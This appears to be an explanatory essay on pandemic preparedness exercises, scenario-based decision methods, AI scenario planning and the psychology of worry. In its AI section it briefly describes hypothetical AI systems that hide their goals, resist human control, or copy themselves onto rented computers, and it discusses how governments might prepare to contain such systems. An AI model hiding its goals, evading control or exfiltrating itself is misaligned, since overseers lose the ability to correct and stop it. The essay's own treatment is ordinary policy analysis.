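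Officials had considered more measures than their plans suggest. An exercise in 2003, after the SARS outbreak in Asia, had drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border controls, protective equipment and care homes. In February 2017 ministers discussed Exercise Cygnus and agreed to consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. They also wanted scenario planning to cover pandemics with different characteristics. None of these three ideas appeared in the board's work plan two months later.

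Three years before the legally enforced stay-at-home order of March 2020, which Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable", British ministers had discussed a voluntary version. But nobody had worked out when to use it, how long people could bear it or how it would affect schools and businesses. The officials who planned for influenza also did not apply what other officials had learned about coronaviruses.

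### Crimson Contagion in the United States

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the real pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it as a series of events during 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) lists tabletop exercises in January and April, a federal seminar in May, and a four-day exercise in August involving federal, state and local officials, companies and charities.

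The invented disease was H7N9, a bird flu that had begun to pass easily between people. According to HuffPost, international tourists spread it from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill. The October draft report also projected 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths, according to an encyclopaedia entry on Knowledge (XXG). The same entry says the main weaknesses were that the federal government lacked enough money for a severe pandemic, participants did not know which agency was responsible for what, and HHS struggled to give hospitals accurate information.

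According to HuffPost's summary of a New York Times report, the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. But it had very little time, since HHS completed a draft report in October 2019 and dated the final version January 2020, the month the coronavirus reached the United States. No government could have restocked its warehouses or passed new funding laws in that time. The administration could have decided more quickly which agency was in charge, because that takes few resources.

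The United States should not be judged only on those few months, because many of its problems were older. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that officials and experts had warned for decades about poor planning and a failure to adapt earlier responses to new threats. The committee's majority, who were political opponents of the administration, also criticised its early response. Federal departments did have plans, and GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), by the audit office that works for Congress, describes a range of joint ones they had already written for biological emergencies.

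Like Cygnus, Crimson Contagion started late in the outbreak. The encyclopaedia entry puts its start 47 days after the first American case, also in the seventh week. A late start makes sense if the purpose is to test the response to crowded hospitals and shortages, but it means that officials in both countries practised coping with a pandemic but not containing it.

### South Korea's exercise on an unknown pneumonia

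On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists worked through an invented outbreak in which a family caught pneumonia on a trip to China, then infected colleagues and medical staff. The participants worked out how to identify the cause and trace its origin, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2020). A version carried by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, adds that the authorities began using these methods on 20 January, when the first suspected coronavirus patient appeared.

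The methods were designed for a disease nobody had seen before. Laboratory staff would first decide which of five groups of symptoms the patients had, such as respiratory or neurological, and then test for the known causes. If every test was negative, they would sequence the genetic material in the samples to look for something new. This works for many diseases, so the exercise would still have been useful if the next outbreak had been a different disease.

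One of the experts involved told Reuters that the exercise led directly to the tools South Korea used against the coronavirus. The dates make this plausible, but the expert had an obvious reason to think well of the exercise, and much of the work was already under way. South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, and in 2018 its disease-control agency set up a laboratory group for unknown diseases. That group had been preparing an exercise about a new coronavirus for more than a year.

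According to Hallett, South Korea had also added hospital beds for isolating patients and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. A tabletop exercise could not have supplied either. Taiwan, which had a similar experience with SARS, also expanded testing rapidly in 2020. The December exercise may have saved South Korea days or weeks, but the laboratories probably mattered more.

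South Korea had only 34 days between its exercise and its first suspected case, far less time than Britain had after Cygnus or Louisiana had after Pam. More time would not necessarily have helped the other governments. South Korea could use its exercise quickly because it was improving an existing system, whereas Britain's exercises repeatedly showed that it lacked one.

### What can these cases prove?

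These cases are a poor guide to how useful exercises usually are, because people tend to look for a forgotten exercise after a disaster has gone badly and pay much less attention to emergencies that go well. In March 2015, for example, English hospitals held an exercise on Ebola and found that they would struggle with several patients at once. The health service then created its programme for dangerous infections. Britain had only three cases of Ebola, and none of the patients infected anyone else. Hallett calls the response and the new programme notable successes, but when there are so few cases, people have little reason to ask what the exercise contributed.

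Looking only at failures can also make unfinished work seem more important than it was. Suppose ten countries hold a pandemic exercise and each leaves half of its recommendations undone. Six then cope well with a pandemic and four cope badly. Investigators in the four countries will find the unfinished recommendations and may blame them for the result, although the six successful countries left just as many undone. To show that unfinished work mattered, researchers would have to check the successful countries too.

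An exercise can also seem more prophetic than it was. Governments rehearse floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and epidemics, and after a disaster people remember the exercise that matches it. An agency that has recently fought a coronavirus and regularly rehearses outbreaks will quite often choose a coronavirus from abroad as its scenario, and one of those exercises may happen to fall just before a real outbreak. The striking date of the South Korean exercise is therefore weak evidence of unusual foresight, though that doesn't make the exercise less useful.

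A poor response also doesn't show that an exercise achieved nothing, because the response might have been worse without it. In Britain, only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local bodies, took part in Cygnus. Researchers could compare how quickly those eight and the other 34 found mortuary space or distributed protective equipment in spring 2020. The eight may have been better organised to begin with, so the researchers would also need records of how prepared each forum was before the exercise in October 2016.

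Most evaluations cover only the exercise itself, not how governments handled a later disaster. After an exercise, the organisers usually write an after-action report on what went well and badly. Several American agencies require one, but a paper published by the National Academies notes that there is no standard way to carry out the review or record its findings. It adds that concern about legal liability can discourage honest reports. These problems make it hard to combine the results of many exercises.

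The usual measures of an exercise's success are also weaker evidence than they seem. Participants who feel more confident afterwards may have learned something or may only have enjoyed the exercise. Finding a gap in a plan is useful, but someone still has to close it. Better scores in a second exercise are stronger evidence, although participants may only have become better at exercises. The most convincing measure is how participants perform in a real emergency compared with similar people who had not rehearsed. This is also the hardest to obtain, because emergencies are rare and many participants will have changed jobs before one occurs. A full evaluation would also consider the time officials spent and any distress the exercise caused.

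The evidence for acting on findings is stronger than the evidence for exercises as a whole. It was clear without a controlled trial that Britain could not test millions of people and that care homes needed support. But the inquiry knew which emergency had occurred, while officials in 2018 had to weigh a possible pandemic against a no-deal Brexit that might be months away. Hallett accepts that exercises are expensive and can distract ministers from urgent matters, but still recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

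### What has Exercise Pegasus shown so far?

Britain's next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025 and involved thousands of people from all four nations. The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants responded to the disease's emergence on 18 September, worked to contain it on 9 October and tried to limit its effects on 30 October (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

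This corrects one fault of Cygnus by making officials deal with the start of the outbreak. The government also deliberately chose a disease unlike those in recent pandemics. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, ministers argue that the lessons will apply to other diseases and ways of spreading. Lessons about who makes decisions probably will, but lessons about protective measures are less likely to, because gloves and clean surfaces matter more for a disease that spreads by touch, and masks for one that spreads through the air.

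The UK government's early findings are that people needed a clearer idea of who decides what, especially in local areas, and that departments must agree in advance which workers get protective equipment first. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that seventeen local forums had already complained of inconsistent guidance and limited resources after Solaris, a smaller warm-up exercise. Confusion over responsibilities was also one of the main findings of Crimson Contagion. Exercises may be better at revealing this kind of problem than at revealing how many tests a laboratory can process in a day, because officials quickly notice when nobody in the room can make a decision.

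As part of the follow-up, the UK government plans to finish a draft law by March 2027 that would cover every kind of pandemic. It also plans to test, at least once a year, its arrangements for distributing protective equipment, and has promised to adapt its response plan for respiratory diseases to the four other main ways in which diseases spread. If officials do this, they will have extended their planning to other kinds of disease, which they did not do after the Cygnus and Alice exercises.

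Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise ending and a plan of action within six. A health minister, Dalton (2025), told Parliament in *Disease Control* that live participation in Exercise Pegasus had ended on 5 November 2025, but the government promised the full report only for winter 2026. Its justification is that Pegasus was not over. Ministers told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, was due in summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Meanwhile, local planners have had to work from early findings. In January 2026, Morton and Ghosh (2026), in *Exercise Pegasus*, gave Kent's councillors a summary of the exercise but told them that the full national report was still to come.

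## How can a set of imagined futures lead to a decision?

A set of imagined futures can lead to a decision if people work out how each option would do in each future, choose between the options by a stated rule, and agree in advance what would make them change course. They still need at least a rough idea of how likely the futures are. Governments and researchers are applying parts of this approach to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but nobody has publicly shown that this work has changed a policy.

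### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which analysts at RAND created in the 1990s, is the best-developed way to test options against many futures. It grew out of an argument about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the conflict would unfold. The modellers refused, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

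One way is to use a model to find where a plan would fail, even if the model is useless for prediction. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures and look for the conditions that the failures have in common. Then they revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

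The port's analysts, for example, could combine ten levels of demand, five interest rates, five dates for the rival's new channel and four building costs to get 1,000 futures. Suppose the full terminal loses money in 300 of them, and in 270 of those the rival opens its channel before 2032. The board then knows that the plan depends largely on when the channel opens. It could decide to add the cranes only if a shipping line signs a lease, then test the new plan in the same 1,000 futures. But the 300 losses don't mean that the full terminal has a 30% chance of losing money, because the analysts chose the combinations and some are much more likely than others.

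In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Using a model with thirty uncertain inputs, they tested the policies in 1,611 futures. All were consistent with economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone was best if clean technology spread easily or climate change did little damage, but the combination was only slightly worse in those futures and was best in the rest. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found no plausible ones.

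Models like this are expensive, so many organisations cannot afford the full method. There is also little evidence that the method improves real decisions, although Gong and colleagues' fishery experiment had an encouraging result.

### Which option would the port regret least?

A board can apply the same idea by hand to a small table. Suppose the port can commit to the whole terminal now, build it in phases, or hold off. The table uses new profit figures for each option, in millions of pounds, to keep the arithmetic simple.

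| Option | High demand | Middling demand | Low demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 100 | 20 | −60 | 70 |
| Build in phases | 70 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Hold | 10 | 15 | 10 | 90 |

Regret here is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. If demand is high, committing earns the most, and the regret is 30 for phasing and 90 for holding. If demand is middling, phasing is best, and the regret is 20 for committing and 25 for holding. If demand is low, holding is best, and the regret is 70 for committing and 10 for phasing. A board that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would build in phases, because phasing's regret is never more than 30.

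Other cautious rules give different answers. If the board compares only the worst result of each option, it should hold, because holding always earns at least 10. The choice of futures matters just as much. If the board never considers low demand, in effect giving it a probability of zero, the largest regret from committing falls to 20 while the largest regret from phasing stays at 30, so the regret rule favors committing.

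### What does a robust strategy cost?

The regret rule ignores how likely each future is. Suppose the board thinks high demand has a 70% chance, middling demand 20% and low demand 10%. The expected value of an option is its average result, weighted by those probabilities:

- Commit: 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × (−60) = 68
- Build in phases: 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 57
- Hold: 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 11

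Committing is now better by £11 million on average. If the board still builds in phases, it gives up that amount to avoid a possible loss of £60 million, which is sensible if the loss would bankrupt the port. A company that owned twenty ports in different parts of the world could absorb one such loss and would probably do better to commit.

The board doesn't need precise probabilities to make this choice. If the middling and low cases are equally likely, phasing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of high demand is below about 57%. If the directors' estimates of that chance range from 20% to 50%, they should all prefer phasing and don't need to agree on a number. If their estimates range from 40% to 75%, they should find out more about demand before they vote. The threshold falls to about 53% if middling demand is twice as likely as low demand.

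This uses probabilities better than either side of the old argument usually proposes. Planners who refuse to estimate probabilities can't tell how much they are giving up for robustness, and a board that relies on a single set of estimates may not notice that a small change in them would reverse its decision.

### How do signposts tell people when to act?

Building in phases earns £70 million in high demand only if the port notices the demand and expands in time. If it reacts late and earns £45 million, committing has the higher expected value once the chance of high demand is above about 42%. Much of the value of a flexible plan therefore depends on choosing good signposts.

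Planners can find signposts by listing the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. The port may be assuming that its largest customer will stay. It could make this more likely by offering a longer lease, and limit its losses if the customer leaves by keeping the right to sell the spare land. The signpost might be the customer opening talks with the rival harbour. A signpost has to appear early enough for the port to act on it. If cranes take two years to arrive, a sign that appears one year before the ships is too late.

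Intelligence agencies have long used similar lists. In the early 1960s, American analysts listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies. But Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it, and that analysts are often poor judges of which events matter. They cite a study of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, in which diplomats often misjudged which events would prove historically important.

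A 2020 proposal attaches a cluster of forecasting questions to each scenario. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague to pass, but a question about marrying a named person by a given date passes.

They apply this to four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to collapse and so give policymakers little guidance. Questions for the triumphant scenario included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If the estimated probability of China controlling Itu Aba rose from 10% to 20%, the change would matter to the US Navy immediately but would be weak evidence about 2050. If forecasts on many different questions all moved the same way,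 the government would have a reason to reconsider its strategy before any of the events happened.

The more the likely answer to a question differs between scenarios, the more that answer should change the board's view. Suppose the port's directors are sure that trade will grow, and think *Full House* and *Passed By* are equally likely. They give a large shipping line an 80% chance of signing a lease at the rival harbour by 2029 in *Passed By*, but 20% in *Full House*. If a line signs, the probability of *Passed By* rises from 50% to 80%. Before the outcome is known, the board can use a forecast. If good forecasters put the chance of a lease at 65%, this implies a 75% chance of *Passed By*, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

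The weak point is the 80% and 20%, which are guesses about invented stories. Only one future will happen at the port, so nobody can check both figures. There is good evidence for short-range forecasting, but Scoblic and Tetlock report no trial of the combined method in their essay. CSET, an American research centre for security and technology, launched a pilot project called Foretell to apply the same idea. It asked a crowd of forecasters narrow, near-term questions relevant to much broader scenarios.

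### How are governments using scenarios to plan for AI?

These methods suit advanced AI because experts disagree about how quickly it will develop and what it will do. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five possible versions of 2030. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows and AI displaces workers only in certain roles and industries. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and some systems hide their goals and resist human control.

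The office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office separated job losses from the wider question of how much people use AI, and rewrote every story. The office does not estimate how likely the scenarios are, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see how those would fare.

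A department could use the scenarios to test a scheme for retraining office workers. The scheme might be adequate in *Slow Burn*, but run out of places and money in *Transformation Economy*, where AI displaces a large share of these workers and most of the profits go abroad. The department could then design a scheme that can expand quickly, and decide in advance which employment figures would trigger the expansion.

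Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments have used the earlier set of scenarios to stress-test policies, but she does not name one that changed as a result. A department could provide much better evidence by publishing its draft policy from before the test, the final version and the reasons for any changes.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts with crises instead of whole futures. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to detect it, take charge and have the legal power to stop it. The researchers collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. They varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid collecting many versions of the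 same story.

If too many of the scenarios involve the same kind of threat, the plan will be skewed toward that threat. American homeland-security planners once used 15 scenarios to work out what the country needed, and 12 of them were about terrorism. A tool that was useful only against terrorists would have seemed useful in 80% of futures.

Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But the researchers rated mobilising institutions as able to decisively change the course of a crisis in only 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use ranked highest on this measure, at 32%.

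The researchers suggest that governments could assign a lead institution for each type of crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is sensible, given the confusion over responsibilities in Crimson Contagion and Exercise Pegasus. The rankings are only illustrative, since the team did the rating itself and rated each item at most twice. Most of its scenarios also fit *Take-Off* better than *Slow Burn*. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios, the mix of scenarios acts as an unstated set of probabilities.

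In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to decide which futures to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecast dates vary with the definition and the method. In a 2023 survey, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now point to the 2030s.

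They also suggest signposts, including AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are sensible to watch, but they don't yet pass the clairvoyance test. Forecasters would need to know which projects count, how often the AI must succeed and what "substantially" means. The wording matters already because the first signpost may be close. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an AI evaluation group, showing that the longest software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

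RAND has also run tabletop exercises on AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a signpost toward a future transformed by AI. A later report in the series, by Sytsma and colleagues (2026), covers 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026, based on two scenarios of economic and social disruption. It collects the problems players identified, the powers and plans they thought governments would need, and their recommendations.

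Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, and the report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. The players' agreement suggests that people from government, business and civil society can't see how current policies would cope with such displacement. It isn't strong evidence that the displacement will happen, because the games started from severe disruption.

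No public evidence yet shows that any of this work has changed a policy. Some of it is very new; RAND published its report on the 26 games on 16 November 2026. But Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show what difference a decision would make. Ministers who learn that mass job losses have a 20% chance still don't know whether a new law would reduce that chance to 10%. A more useful forecast would give the probability with the law and without it.

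### How many scenarios are enough?

Recent work on AI uses very different numbers of scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, the UK government has five, and Mengesha and colleagues have 28. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 futures for their climate study. People can discuss only a few futures, even though a computer can test a plan in thousands. In robust decision making, analysts use software to search the thousands of results for the conditions that make a plan fail, then turn those conditions into a handful of scenarios.

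Another scenario is worth adding if it might change the ranking of the options or reveal a new way for a plan to fail. Suppose the port adds a future with middling demand and a strike that costs it £10 million whatever it has built. The regrets are the same as without the strike, because every option loses the same amount. This scenario may be useful for contingency planning, but it doesn't help the board choose between the three options. The low-demand future is much more valuable, because leaving it out changes which option ranks first.

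Adding scenarios also takes time and attention. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 AI scenarios would take 1,820 judgements, even if only one person rated each pair. Wack found six scenarios too many for Shell's managers, so four or five is probably a reasonable number for a board to discuss, provided someone has first searched a larger set for ways the plan could fail.

### Do AI-generated scenarios add variety?

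Language models can make scenario building faster. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* how two companies used them. Fazer, a Finnish food company, and Unum, a British insurer, began by identifying what their managers already assumed about the future. Staff then built alternatives in workshops. At Unum, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or destroying jobs, and worked out how each could lead to a different 2040. Language models helped with research and turned the results into stories.

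Fazer and Unum produced the stories and videos in an estimated 50% and 40% less time, respectively. Two of the article's four authors work for these companies, and the article doesn't measure whether the decisions improved. Both companies kept only a small number of scenarios. Fazer wrote about six and dropped a few, while Unum kept three alternatives to its managers' existing view. People worked out most of the differences between the futures before a model wrote the final versions.

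A language model may do worse when it has to supply the contrast itself. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people wrote from the same prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by one model and the other two were by a second model and a person, they picked the second model's story 91% of the time. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, hardly helped.

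These were short pieces of fiction, so strategic scenarios might turn out differently, but related work has found the same problem. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), language models made very similar economic forecasts even when researchers gave them different personas, whereas human experts disagreed much more. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made individual ideas more original, but the models' ideas still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

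Some researchers doubt that the problem is so serious. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' metaphors about time fall into only two groups. They found that 80.5% of 750 responses compared time to a river, but the rest included many rarer metaphors, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Changing the prompt increased the measured variety. They don't conclude that models are as varied as people, because the original study had no human responses for comparison.

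If scenarios follow the same pattern, asking for more of them will produce some variety, but inefficiently. Suppose 80% of a model's scenarios for the port involve a trade war. In a set of twenty, about sixteen would then involve one. A cause that appears in 1% of scenarios would be missing from a set of 100 more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%). The port would do better to choose different causes first and ask for one scenario about each.

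A well-written scenario can also seem convincing to experts without containing much thought about time. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell machine-written scenarios from human ones, yet the models failed to distinguish between 2030, 2040 and 2050. Those models are now old, and newer ones may handle dates much better.

Software can also create variety by following explicit rules. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that takes a list of countries or shipping routes and rules about what can happen to them, then finds every outcome that a limited number of events could produce. For six countries, starting from January 2021, it found possible wars between five of the 15 pairs. These included all three wars that broke out among the six countries over the next five years.

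Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, and picking the most hostile pairs might have worked as well. The shipping test is weaker. The program's outcomes for the Suez Canal included its closure and the diversion of ships, both of which happened, but the set had only three outcomes, so a match was not surprising. The program also missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

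The port could test whether generated scenarios are worth having by asking its own staff for five and a language model for fifty. Reviewers who did not know who or what wrote each story would test the terminal plan against all of them and list the different ways it could fail. The board would gain little from reading the model's fifty stories if they added only one or two failures to the list, though even one story might justify the effort if it revealed a serious weakness that the staff had missed.

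## How does worry differ from planning, and what does it cost?

Planning deals with a specific problem and ends when someone chooses what to do. Worry goes over possible disasters in general terms and often ends without a choice, so people can spend hours on it and be no better prepared. Worrying also makes them feel worse and takes up attention they need for hard problems, and people who worry a lot tend to sleep badly. But a worry that doesn't come true may still have been useful, because some unlikely dangers are worth a precaution.

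### When does planning turn into worry?

Suppose the port's finance director fears that its largest customer will leave. She could work out how much income the port would lose, decide it needs a loan to cover six months, and arrange to ring the bank on Monday. Or she could lie awake thinking that the customer might leave, that the bank might lose patience, and that everyone will blame her. She imagines the same event in both cases, but she decides what to do about it only in the first.

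Hirsch, Beale and colleagues (2019), in *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, argue that worrying in words is part of the problem, because verbal worries tend to be vague and change topic before the person has settled anything. In one of their experiments, people who practised thinking about a worry in images, which are usually more specific, had fewer unwanted negative thoughts afterwards than people who worried in words. In *Verbal worry facilitates attention to threat in high-worriers*, however, a period of worry made people more anxious and lowered their mood whether they used words or images.

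Worry may start as an attempt to solve a problem. *The Dual Effects of Critical Thinking Disposition on Worry* cites research in which people who reported tackling their problems actively also worried more. A belief that they had a duty to keep thinking seemed to explain the link. The researchers measured this belief with statements like "It is irresponsible to stop thinking."

In *What if your worry problem is really a planning problem?*, the psychologist Paul Sharp treats chronic worry as planning that has gone wrong. According to Sharp, the brain weighs the likely benefit of more planning against the effort. Chronic worriers may start too early, for example by preparing in bed for a job interview that is months away. They may also refuse to stop until they have a plan with a 95% chance of success, which may not exist. And they may plan the wrong things, such as how to breathe during the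 interview instead of how to answer the difficult questions.

This description is useful, but Sharp has not yet shown that it is right. In *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025), he acknowledges that clinicians have suggested but not shown how anxiety changes planning. He hopes to measure these biases with mazes and similar tasks, where researchers know all the rules and can work out which moves a person considered.

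### What is generalised anxiety disorder?

Much of the research on worry concerns people with generalised anxiety disorder (GAD), a condition of persistent, excessive and hard-to-control worry about several topics. A diagnosis also requires at least three other symptoms, such as tiredness, poor sleep or trouble concentrating. Hirsch, Beale and colleagues report that 6–7% of adults in Europe and America have GAD at some point, and that untreated cases often last for decades. One European estimate of its cost is €5,308 per patient per year, including medical care and lost work. Many patients also have depression or another anxiety disorder, so worry alone probably doesn't account for the full cost.

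People's tendency to worry varies continuously, and some people without generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) worry as much as patients who have it. Hirsch, Mathews and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of worry in Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, compared these two groups by asking people to focus on their breathing and report what was on their minds whenever a tone sounded. People with GAD reported an average of about 3.3 negative thoughts, compared with 1.9 for equally high worriers without it, and their thoughts were also more negative. Findings about GAD may therefore exaggerate what worry does to most people. Researchers also dispute where the disorder begins. Ruscio, Rassaby and colleagues (2024), in *The case for eliminating excessive worry as a requirement*, argue for dropping the condition that the worry be excessive.

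### Why do people keep worrying?

Psychologists have several explanations for why people persist with something so unpleasant, and more than one may apply to the same person.

The first is intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to react badly to not knowing what will happen. If the finance director cannot bear even a 5% chance of losing the customer, she will never finish thinking about it, because thinking won't reduce the chance to zero. In *What predicts change in generalized anxiety disorder severity?*, Parkinson, Styba-Nelson and Penney (2026) followed 372 students who worried a lot and found that intolerance of uncertainty was associated with changes in how much they worried over four months.

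An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though it measured indecision rather than worry. In *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness*, people read about a woman and wrote her some advice. One group read that she was reckless and urged her to take uncertainty more seriously, while another read that she was overcautious and urged her to relax about it. The first group became more indecisive themselves than the second. This may help explain why worry so often ends without a decision.

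People may also worry because they believe it prepares or protects them. Meynen (2011), in *Generalized anxiety disorder and online intelligence*, quotes typical beliefs such as "worrying keeps me safe". Fishback, Chriki and colleagues (2020), in *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry*, list six beliefs that are common among people with generalized anxiety disorder: that worry motivates them, helps them solve problems, prepares them for the worst, helps them avoid bad events, distracts them from something more upsetting, and, superstitiously, makes the event they worry about less likely.

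Among the 109 students in Fishback and colleagues' own study, those who believed more strongly that worry is useful had more severe symptoms (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who worry a lot could be looking for reasons to justify it, but in an earlier study, patients worried less when therapists challenged such beliefs, and those whose beliefs changed most improved most.

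Some worriers believe they should consider as many possibilities as they can before stopping, whereas other people stop when they no longer feel like continuing. Earlier research linked the first rule to longer bouts of worry, but among the students as a whole it had almost no correlation with the severity of worry (0.06). This correlation appeared mainly among students whose heart rhythms suggested good control over their thoughts. Scenario workshops avoid an open-ended search by making the group narrow down its list.

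A third explanation is that people credit worry when nothing bad happens. Suppose the finance director worries before every contract renewal, and the customer renews nine times out of ten. Each time the customer renews, she feels relief and may come to think the worry helped. If the customer leaves and she copes better than she feared, she may credit the worry for that too. Przeworski and Newman (2024), summarising a series of studies, report that worry was reinforced both by pleasant feelings and by escape from unpleasant ones. It is difficult to show that this reinforcement keeps people worrying for years.

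The fourth explanation is that people worry to avoid a sudden drop in mood. Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera proposed this in 2011 as the contrast avoidance model. They think people with GAD fear going from happy to miserable more than they mind being miserable all along. Worry keeps their mood low, so bad news can't lower it much further, and good news comes as a relief.

Several studies fit this account. *Contrast avoidance model of worry and generalized anxiety disorder* (2020), a review, describes an experiment in which people with GAD or depression watched upsetting film clips. Those who had worried or brooded beforehand had a smaller drop in mood than those who had relaxed. In *The Effects of Worry in Daily Life*, 31 people with GAD and 37 without it answered questions ten times a day for eight days. When they worried more, they felt more keyed up an hour later, but their thoughts were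 less likely to turn sharply worse.

Part of this result may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates their distress at 7 out of 10 can get only three points worse. And even if worry cushions bad news, people may not be worrying for that reason. Zhang, Llera and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Validation of the Chinese version of the Contrast Avoidance Questionnaires*. Chinese students who agreed with statements like "I worry to prevent my emotions from dropping suddenly" tended to have more symptoms of GAD. But people often misjudge their own motives, and Llera and Newman, who proposed the theory, both worked on the study.

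Critics cited in the 2020 review doubt that people could learn to tolerate constant worry just to soften rare events. They also point out that worry often starts spontaneously. In their view, anxiety is the body's default state and stops only when a person recognises that they are safe, so researchers should ask what prevents worriers from noticing safety. This objection applies to the third explanation as well as the fourth.

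In Parkinson and colleagues' study, students' negative beliefs about worrying, such as the belief that they couldn't control it, predicted worry better than any of these explanations. This finding is partly circular, because worry has to be hard to control to count as GAD.

The evidence is firmer that a habit of interpreting events as threats keeps people worrying. Hirsch, Beale and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers with generalized anxiety disorder listened at home to ambiguous stories on ten occasions. Some heard stories that ended harmlessly, while others heard stories that stayed unresolved. A month later, the first group worried less and was less anxious and depressed. This shows that changing how people interpret uncertain events can change how much they worry, though it does not explain where the habit came from.

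### How often do worries come true?

In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman describe a treatment in which 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder recorded their worries when prompted over ten days. Participants reviewed their entries each night and tracked what happened over thirty days. Independent raters coded the records and found that 91.4% of the worries did not come true. The most common figure for an individual participant was 100%. An earlier study, cited in the 2020 review, put the proportion at 85–91%.

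The participants had expected their worries to come true far more often than they did. In *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*, Sloat quotes LaFreniere as saying that some people felt a worry had an 85% chance of coming true while rationally putting the chance at zero. Telling them the odds might not help much, since they had already rationally judged the worry unlikely. The gap also resembles the way vivid stories inflated the probability estimates of Tetlock's experts.

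The study was small, and everyone in it had a disorder defined by excessive worry, so the figure for other people could be quite different. Participants reported the outcomes themselves, and someone who expects the worst may count a mildly awkward meeting as the disaster they predicted. Thirty days is also too short to test fears about the distant future, such as an illness in old age.

The most common figure, 100% of worries not coming true, is less striking than it sounds. If each worry independently has an 8.6% chance of coming true, someone who records ten worries has about a 41% chance of seeing none come true (0.914¹⁰). Someone who has this result over a month has been fairly lucky, and could be wrong to conclude that their worries never come true.

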